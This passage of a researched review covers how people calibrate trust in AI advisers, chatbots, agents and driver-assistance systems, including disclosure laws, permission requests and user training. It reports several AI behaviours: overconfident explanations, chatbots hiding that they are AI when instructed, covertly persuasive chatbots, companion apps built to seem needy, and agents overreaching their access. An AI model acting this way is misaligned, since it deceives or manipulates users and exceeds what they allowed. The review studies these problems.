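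In a second experiment, people trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and those with no explanation least. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

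Expressions of doubt had a more useful effect. People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and most likely when it began with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of always matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the responses in which the two matched. People's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The exact phrase may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

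Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful usually had no better one. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to answer for themselves, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

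Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' explanations sounded more certain than the models' internal confidence warranted. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. After giving an answer, a model may also produce the text most likely to follow it, which would usually be an argument for that answer. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the exact figures are out of date, but readers still face the same problem whenever an answer's wording does not reflect how likely it is to be right.

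### Sources, contradictions and highlighted words

Links to sources let readers check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with supporting details and whether it included clickable sources. Supporting details increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

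People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not put the contradictions there on purpose, so something else about those three may have made people suspicious. The finding still suggests that software could help readers simply by pointing out where an answer is inconsistent.

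Sources can also mislead people. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that found AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements, and an experiment in which people rarely clicked on the links. In their own experiment, people felt more confident when an answer came with sources, details or both, and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The 400 participants answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again. All three methods reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so they would have had less reason to recheck their answers.

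Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed confidence displays on 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with a language model's help, and the model was wrong on four of them. One group saw no scores. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

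| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Final answer was right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Only the word-level scores significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, making them agree more often. None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of people's answers. People who saw step-level scores searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no scores, and followed fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Skipping the search would be reasonable if the scores were good, but they came from the same model that produced the answer, and such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong.

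The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also used its own graphics and two of the three scoring methods differed. The researchers chose commonly used methods and did not select answers with accurate scores, so the results describe what people may do with the scores developers can easily provide today, and better scores might have helped.

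### Warnings about errors and limitations

Major chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Ventura and colleagues tested a more specific warning in their experiment with AI assessments of skin lesions. Participants saw a picture of each lesion, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result.

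Ventura and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of the AI's predictions, which were reliable in one, unreliable in another and mixed in the third. The fifth had the mixed examples and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. People who saw this demonstration showed more awareness of the AI's limits when asked a follow-up question.

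People who saw the warning trusted the individual predictions more than those who got no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for participants' knowledge and general willingness to trust AI. The warned group also scored higher on a general questionnaire about trust in the system, but after the same adjustments that difference could have been due to chance.

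The warning itself may not have raised the ratings, because the group that saw it also saw examples. People who saw the mixed examples without the warning gave ratings in between, which did not differ significantly from either group's. The higher ratings were not necessarily too high, since ratings in every group were close to the share of predictions that were right. The particular cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely trust ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction accounted for only about 3% more.

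Participants gave ratings but never had to act on a prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have changed their behavior. Someone who rates an assessment at 73 might still see a doctor about the mole.

Many chatbot users have already had a more vivid warning from seeing a hallucination, which is a fluent but false answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected written answers from 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. About half (49%) said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some lost trust during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

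A quarter of participants said they checked answers when an error would matter, for instance in university work, but did not check everyday ones. This resembles the rule for using a confidence score, except that users rely on how plausible an answer seems to them instead of on a number. It fails when a false answer seems plausible, and 14% of participants were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

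People may check AI answers less carefully than they say. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified answers and 11% said they never did, but some who claimed to check everything also said they accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a much larger international survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. When asked what would help, 20% of their own participants wanted sources, 16% wanted clearer warnings, and some asked for a confidence score.

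### When information improves decisions

A low confidence score or an expression of doubt can lead people to recheck an answer, but they also need a way to catch the error, as with the robot that did two types of job. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had these cues but no way to catch errors. The highlighted path in the large maze provided both, and it is the clearest case of an explanation improving people's decisions.

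The most useful aid therefore depends on the user. Laypeople on unfamiliar subjects need a source they can read or a person they can ask. A score alone will mostly make them uneasy about an answer they still accept. A specialist could do more with the same score, because they may know the right answer once they have a reason to think about it. These experiments provide little direct evidence for that, because most of them used members of the public recruited online. Feeling knowledgeable is not enough, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better than others at judging the model's answers.

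Information is most likely to backfire when it makes an answer more persuasive without making it easier to test, which is the problem with long explanations. It can also backfire by replacing an outside check, as the step-by-step scores seem to have done. Correcting an error may be more useful than explaining it. Ding and colleagues planned for their chatbot prototype to respond to overtrust with an explanation, but in the logs, corrections narrowed the gap between estimated trust and trustworthiness in all six cases where they occurred. This is weak evidence because there were only six cases and no comparison group.

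The more accurate an AI adviser is, the harder it is to justify checking its answers. If it is wrong once in 100 answers and an error wastes an hour, the expected loss per answer is 36 seconds. A sensible user will not spend five minutes checking each answer, and so will miss every error. If an error would waste 100 hours, the expected loss is an hour and the user should check every answer, but many people will have stopped checking after 99 good ones. Checks that take only seconds would help in both cases. For example, the AI could show the sentence in the source that supports its answer.

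## Telling people what a chatbot or AI agent is

A link to a source helps readers check an answer, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about who or what gave it. A customer may think a bank's chatbot is a human employee. Someone who knows that a companion app is software may still believe it misses them. People who use an AI agent to act on their accounts and files may be wrong about what it can access.

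*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 UK adults, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Most of these experiences involved customer service.

### Why people treat software socially

People began treating chatbots as if they understood long before chatbots were good at conversation. In 1966, ELIZA, one of the first, created this illusion with far simpler methods than today's language models use.

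*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) attributes the habit of treating a chatbot as a person to its wording, shows of memory and emotional responsiveness. "I'm sorry to hear that" is phrased as if the speaker feels sorry. A name makes it easier to think of separate replies as coming from one character. If the app asks about the job interview the user mentioned last week, it seems to share a past with them, as a friend would.

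*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, warns that tailored replies, remembered details, a stable personality and expressed emotion can all strengthen attachment. It advises developers not to imply that an AI has needs the user must satisfy. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companion chatbots that are programmed to seem needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them every day.

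These cues also affect users who know that a chatbot is a program. Such users may still attribute intentions to it.

It is harder to say whether people are wrong to attribute feelings to a chatbot, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious. Some think that a machine would have experiences if it processed information in the right way, while others think that experience depends on being alive or on something else that computers lack. A chatbot's own statements can't settle this, because it learned to write from text in which people describe their feelings. Calling a chatbot "not human" in a notice is accurate whichever view is right, but adding that it "feels nothing" would mean taking a side.

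### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, New York's law on AI companions and California's law on companion chatbots all require some form of disclosure, and all three are now in force. The EU rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The grace period until 2 December 2026 mentioned in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* covered only the marking of AI-generated content by older systems. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog.

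The table compares the duties to notify users in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

| | EU | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that interacts directly with people | AI companions | Companion chatbots |
| What users must learn | They are interacting with an AI system | They are not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
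| When a notice is due | By the start of the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for users known to be minors |
| Reminders | In riskier contexts, according to official guidelines | At least every three hours, for everyone | At least every three hours, for users known to be minors |
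| Who can enforce it | Mainly national authorities, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The state's Attorney General | Injured users can sue |

California's reminder must also suggest taking a break. The state's law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service, where the British survey found most of the confusion, but the EU rule does.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how a company should carry out the EU duty. The company should first work out who is likely to interact with the system, including children, older people and people with disabilities, and adapt the notice to them. It should then tell people plainly, where the conversation takes place, that they are talking to an AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word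 "assistant" or a statement that the service "uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders where people may become attached or dependent, where they are in distress, or where being misled would be harmful, as with financial or health advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused.

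Chatbots did not reliably disclose that they were AI when asked. *RealityTest* asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Others were personal questions, such as whether the other party was married, or requests for something a chatbot might be unable to do, such as a video call. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models' disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, and the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. A single instruction to hide the AI's identity cut disclosure to below 30% even in the best models.

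*Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that developers should build models that answer honestly when asked directly whether they are an AI. That would help when a company leaves out the notice, provided the company could not switch the behaviour off with one instruction. It would do less for the many people who never ask directly.

### What changes when people know

The EU rule is partly meant to help people judge how much to trust AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the kind of label the rule requires. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions to promote a named policy and conceal that aim.

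| What participants saw | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no meaningful effect on persuasion, on warmth towards the chatbot or on how manipulative people found the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people already knew what the chatbot was, since at least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

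*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which people read arguments labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. About 95% of people who saw the AI label thought an AI had written the text, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between texts labelled as AI and texts labelled as human. Many people may judge an argument by its content, regardless of who wrote it.

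Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence, which suggests that they care more about its purpose than about what it is. But the instructions told the chatbot to conceal its purpose, and that alone may have put people off. The experiment also did not test whether people rejected the bad arguments and kept the good ones. Because the chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, being less persuaded does not necessarily mean that people judged its arguments better.

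Labels seem to matter more for intimacy. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in online exchanges designed to build a relationship quickly, with replies written beforehand by humans or a language model. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* similarly reports that people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they believed a person had written them.

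Knowing that the listener is a machine can make people feel less close to it, but it can also make them more open. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* reviews studies in which people who believed they were talking to a computer felt less afraid of revealing things about themselves and seemed more willing to share private information. Other research suggests that distrust may outweigh this effect in healthcare. If people confide in a chatbot because it can't gossip, they may forget that the company behind it can store what they type, and a notice that says only "this is an AI" would not remind them.

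Experiments based on one conversation provide little evidence about emotional dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular contact to form. Most of the evidence on dependence comes from surveys. In a survey of 123 users of the companion app Replika, people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, such as withdrawal symptoms, but such a survey can't show which came first.

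### The objection to repeated reminders

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Laws requiring these reminders are based on the assumption that people will become less attached if they keep in mind that the chatbot isn't human. But several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder might even deepen their attachment.

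The greater worry is that reminders could cause distress. A lonely person who gets comfort from a chatbot may also be sad that it is not a person, and one could arrive when they most need support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. There is some evidence for the milder worry about sadness. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". No notice had prompted this feeling, so the remark shows that the sadness exists but not that reminders cause it.

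The Commission's guidelines take nearly the opposite position, though not in reply to the paper. They call for reminders, especially when users are distressed or forming attachments, so that users stay aware of what they are talking to. One reason to repeat the reminder is that this awareness may fade during long role-play. *RealityTest* recognises this as a kind of confusion, but only 7 of its 356 reports involved companions or therapy bots. Supporters of reminders could also point out that California's includes a suggestion to take a break, which may help someone who was never confused.

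Both sides may be right about different users. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest people, and other studies in which heavy use was associated with lower well-being. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and call for research on when to send or pause them. Michigan State University (2026) adds that the best wording is also unknown. An initial notice and an honest answer to anyone who asks carry little of the risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe, while a fixed three-hour timer carries more. The New York provision makes no exception for a user in crisis.

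### What users think an agent can reach

An AI agent can email people who never chose to use it and who may not know that an AI wrote the message. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should therefore disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for.

People who use an AI agent usually know that it is an AI but may not know how much it can see and do. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's computer, where it can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send messages. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks it to summarise recent communications. The user may expect it to read a few messages, but it may read several channels, consult a connected account and save new information for later tasks.

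Running an agent at home can make it harder to notice what the agent accesses. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes one user who liked local control because "your data stays yours" and another who called system-level access "a security minefield". The first user may own the computer and still not know which files the agent has opened.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 and surveyed 115 software practitioners who used agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63% sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so more than a third must have given both answers. The interviews suggest this may be because people felt confident about what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure how an agent chose its actions or used their data. These were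 experienced users, and people outside the software industry may understand less.

An agent can also surprise people when it works perfectly. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve actions first (4.65). Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as a success. Pochampally and colleagues think trust was low because an email can't be undone and other people see it. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not lower trust in the same way. Since only one task involved sending anything, another feature of that task could explain the result.

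### Whether people read permission requests

Many agents ask before they run a command or change a file. Users who read and understand the request can correct any wrong beliefs they have about what the agent is doing.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about approval requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people may not notice or admit it. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This resembles automation complacency, except that both the agent's good record and its constant questions wear down the user's attention.

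Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure showing that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A user who reads them all and refuses only the harmful ones approves 95%. A user who approves 93% at random lets through about nine of the 10 harmful ones. Since careful and careless users can have nearly the same approval rate, researchers need to know which requests should have been refused.

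*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its participants had no professional software background, and some of them set plain-language rules in advance for what an agent could do. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went too far. The rules blocked fewer of these actions than either approving each action separately or leaving the review to an AI. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

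Even a careful reader can't tell what some approval requests would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests whose effect was unclear. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

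People do draw some sensible distinctions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Preferring read-only access is reasonable if the main danger is damage to files, but an agent that can read a confidential document and use the internet could still leak it.

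In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make an action's consequences clear and show whether the user can undo it. They also warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. An agent could tell the user that a command will delete 40 files that have no backup, which the user can judge without reading code. If agents asked less often about actions that are easy to undo, people would have more attention for requests like this one.

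## Training people to know a system's limits

While a clear permission request informs people when they have to decide, training tries to correct their beliefs earlier, so that they recognise a risky situation when they meet one. Most drivers of partly automated cars neither seek nor receive training. In focus groups for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), owners said they had learned mainly by trial and error, usually in the car or with family and friends.

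### Six months of trial and error

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 37 drivers through their first six months with adaptive cruise control. All of them had recently bought their first car with the feature. They took the same test six times, marking 20 statements true or false and describing what the car would do in three traffic situations. Eight questions covered what the system does, and 15 covered its limits. Drivers also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

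| | Start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Score on what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Score on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Overall score | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Drivers already knew most of what the system does, so they mainly had its limits left to learn. Their scores on those limits rose by about eight points, which could be chance in a group this small (p = 0.07). Their confidence also rose, by much too large an amount to be chance. Confidence clearly grew more than knowledge did, although the two measures are not directly comparable because a driver with no confidence at all would get 25% on the confidence scale.

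The averages also hide large differences between drivers. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their final score and confidence.

| Group | Drivers | Final score | Change in score (points) | Final confidence | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
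| Weak but confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The drivers who understand the system poorly but feel confident are the most worrying, because they have little reason to look anything up. They were the largest of the four groups, at nearly a third of the drivers, although AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* (2022), the press release on the study, calls them a small group. It also lists some of the drivers' false beliefs: that adaptive cruise control reacts to stationary objects such as construction cones, that it steers, and that it works in all weather.

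The changes in the table are partly due to how the drivers were sorted into groups. A driver who happened to do badly on the last test would be put in a weak group and seem to have got worse. It is safer to conclude that about half of the drivers still understood the system poorly after six months, and most of those were confident anyway.

Drivers who learn by trial and error learn only about the situations they encounter. Carney and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved quickly at first and levelled off after about 115 miles, and they seemed less aware of the limits they had not encountered. An owner who never comes up behind a motorcycle at the edge of the lane won't find out that the system may miss it, and every uneventful trip makes them more confident that they know the car.

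After the six months, 27 of the drivers used adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator. In one event, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle. The system did not detect the motorcycle, so the driver's car accelerated towards it. In the other events, the hazard was roadworks or a car that had drifted towards the hard shoulder. Drivers with higher test scores did not react measurably faster.

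The researchers then added the results of two groups from an earlier experiment, one with extensive training and one with almost none. In this larger sample, people with higher scores did react faster in all three events. The trained group also scored higher than the six-month owners, though it reacted significantly faster only to the motorcycle. This is fairly good evidence that understanding affects behaviour, but the researchers had formed the earlier groups by screening people as well as training them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

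### Two experiments on driver training

If a short introduction can teach more than six months of driving, it helps to know what that introduction should contain. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments for the AAA Foundation, each with 60 people. Participants learned about adaptive cruise control, partial driving automation and lane keeping assistance, which gently steers the car back if it drifts towards a lane marking. They took a knowledge test before and after the training, then drove in a simulator, where they had to switch a system off whenever they thought it had reached its limits.

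The first experiment compared three kinds of content, with 20 people in each group. Everyone watched a video about how to operate the systems and where they work poorly, for instance in fog. For one group, the video also covered the driver's role, including overtrust and distraction. Another group got feedback on the first test. Software marked their answers and gave the correct ones, and a researcher explained their mistakes. The table shows how many percentage points each group gained.

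| Training | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping assistance | Partial driving automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 11.9 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Video with the driver's role | 10.8 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Video and feedback | 29.2 | 12.4 | 15.8 |

Every kind of training raised scores, and feedback raised them most. But the second test repeated the questions from the first, and the feedback group had already been told the answers, so some of them may have remembered an answer without understanding it. The feedback group's advantage was significant only for adaptive cruise control, where it had started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve.

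In the simulator, the three groups made the right decision between 68% and 72% of the time, with no significant difference between them. But the group taught about the driver's role kept a steadier position in their lane than the feedback group. That result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to have treated repeated drives by the same person as independent.

The second experiment compared ways of delivering the same content, with 15 people in each group. Two groups watched a video, which paused for one group to answer questions. The other two learned in a Hyundai Elantra on a test track. In one of these groups, a researcher demonstrated the systems while driving, and in the other, the researcher let the participant drive. The test scores in the table are averages over the three systems.

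| Training | Score before | Score after | Correct decisions in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Video with questions | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| Demonstration in the car | 79% | 93% | 67% |
| Practice in the car | 74% | 89% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training in the car taught people more than video did. Every group's raw score improved by about 14 points, so the difference appears only after the analysis adjusts for things like starting scores, because people who start higher have less left to learn.

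Neither the setting nor the style of training significantly affected decisions. In the two situations most like the in-car practice, a sharp curve and a construction zone, the group trained in the car and the group trained by video each made 36 correct decisions out of 60. This result, from the report's own table, does not support the report's suggestion that people trained in the car may have done better in those situations.

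People who had practised driving the car on the track reported less trust in the systems than those who had answered questions during a video, with average scores of 52 and 66, but rated the systems as more useful. Practice may have shown them what the systems were good for and where the systems needed help, but the experiment did not test whether their trust was better calibrated.

Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology*, which reports on an earlier American project, also found that the type of training made no difference to knowledge, trust or performance. Zhang and colleagues found that no kind of training led to better decisions than another, but they had no untrained group, so their experiments could not show whether training itself affects decisions.

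### Why knowledge did not settle the decision

Someone can know that a system works poorly in the dark and still leave it on in a tunnel. In the first experiment, 98% of decisions were right in heavy traffic, but only 43% in a dark tunnel and 48% on a road with faded lane markings. Traffic is an obvious hazard, and braking counted as switching off adaptive cruise control, so a driver who slowed down for the cars ahead would have been marked right even if they knew nothing about the system.

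In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues programmed the systems to keep working in every scenario, including the tunnel, to test whether drivers recognised the limits by themselves. A few participants said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw no failure. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but their measure does not distinguish drivers who then relax, which is unsafe, from drivers who watch the system closely and may be quite safe.

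The same thing happens on real roads. A system may work well many times in conditions its maker does not recommend it for, and each success gives drivers a reason to doubt what they were taught about its limits.

Drivers also have to act in time. The second experiment had 28 collisions in 540 drives, all by people who had just been trained. Twelve happened on the sharp curve, where drivers apparently failed to anticipate the bend or expected adaptive cruise control to slow down for it. Eight happened in heavy traffic, the only scenario where the system actually failed. All but six of the 60 drivers made the right decision there, so at least two of the eight who crashed must have made it too late.

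People taking a written test have time to think and know which system the question is about, but on the road they have to notice the situation first. This may be why practice in a simulator seems to help more than reading. In a 2012 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who practised with a collision warning system in a simulator understood it better and drove more safely than those who had only a manual. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

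### Lessons that drivers will finish

Training also has to reach people. In a 2025 road study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route, using its partial driving automation. They believed the car was a prototype. They had access to training materials, but nobody told them to use any. Half could watch a video while parked. The other half could play short interactive lessons, which the car offered at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

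More than 80% of the people offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. A significantly higher share of people reported using the lessons than the video or the flip-book. In the earlier focus groups, owners liked learning in the car but rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff.

The study did not test whether the lessons worked. Drivers may also be less interested outside a study, when they are driving their own cars to work. And a lesson during a drive could distract the driver. The researchers chose a route with little traffic and started each lesson on a straight stretch with no merging cars, but a carmaker would find it hard to guarantee those conditions for every customer.

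### Teaching with chosen examples

A driving course can list a system's limits because the system's maker knows many of them, but an AI adviser's weaknesses are often harder to put into words. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to onboard an adviser's users by teaching them its weaknesses through a small number of well-chosen cases.

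The method starts with past cases with known answers. For each case, software compares how likely the person and the AI are to be wrong, then labels it "rely on the AI" or "answer alone".

It then needs a model of how people learn. The researchers assume that a person starts with a rule of thumb, such as asking the AI when they feel unsure. After a lesson, the person applies what they learned to any new case that seems similar enough to the example, and uses the old rule otherwise. If several examples are similar enough, the closest count most.

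With this model, the software can estimate how many mistakes the person and the AI would still make together after each lesson. It tries each possible example, picks the one that leaves the fewest mistakes, and repeats this to find the next. It can also require that most of the cases around an example have the same label, so that the lesson holds for the whole group.

The learner reads a passage and a question, and either answers it or lets the AI answer without first seeing its response. They then see the correct answer and the AI's reasons. Next, they see two similar cases, one where they should rely on the AI and one where they shouldn't, to show where the lesson stops applying. Finally, they write a rule in their own words. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* gives the example "This AI is not good at predicting flowers."

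| Participants | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Trained, and wrote an accurate rule | 63% |
| Trained, but did not write an accurate rule | 54% |
| Not trained, but could see the AI's answers | 57% |

Almost half of the trained participants wrote accurate rules. Overall, the trained group did about as well as the untrained group, which is what an even mix of 63% and 54% would give. It did so even though the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding.

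The nine-point gap between the first two rows is weaker evidence for the training. Nobody was assigned to write an accurate rule, so the people who did may have been more careful readers to begin with. Even they were wrong on more than a third of the questions. Some of those questions may have been too hard for both the person and the AI, but Mozannar also says that people did not always follow their own rules, and the researchers do not know why.

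Half of the learners had failed to work out the rule, so the next version supplied it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded when untrained people relied on an AI. Their software then searched for groups of similar cases in which those habits led to mistakes. A language model described each group and corrected its description by comparing cases inside the group with similar ones outside it.

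Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.2%, compared with no onboarding, when people had to spot traffic lights in poor-quality images. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and showing people the software's recommendations without onboarding made them do worse. So even a correct rule written by somebody else isn't always enough to improve people's accuracy.

### Showing people where a robot is likely to fail

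Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on text and images, but a robot maker could choose which failures to show people in much the same way. For example, records of 1,000 jobs by a household robot might show three situations in which it often fails.

| Situation | Jobs | Failures | Failures the owner already prevents | Failures left to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfull cups | 50 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
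| Clear glasses | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wet plates | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot fails most often with overfull cups, but the owner can see that they will spill and already steps in. A lesson about overfull cups would prevent at most three more failures. The first lesson should therefore cover clear glasses and include a contrasting case, such as a coloured glass of the same shape that the robot picks up easily. The maker would also have to weight failures by the harm they do.

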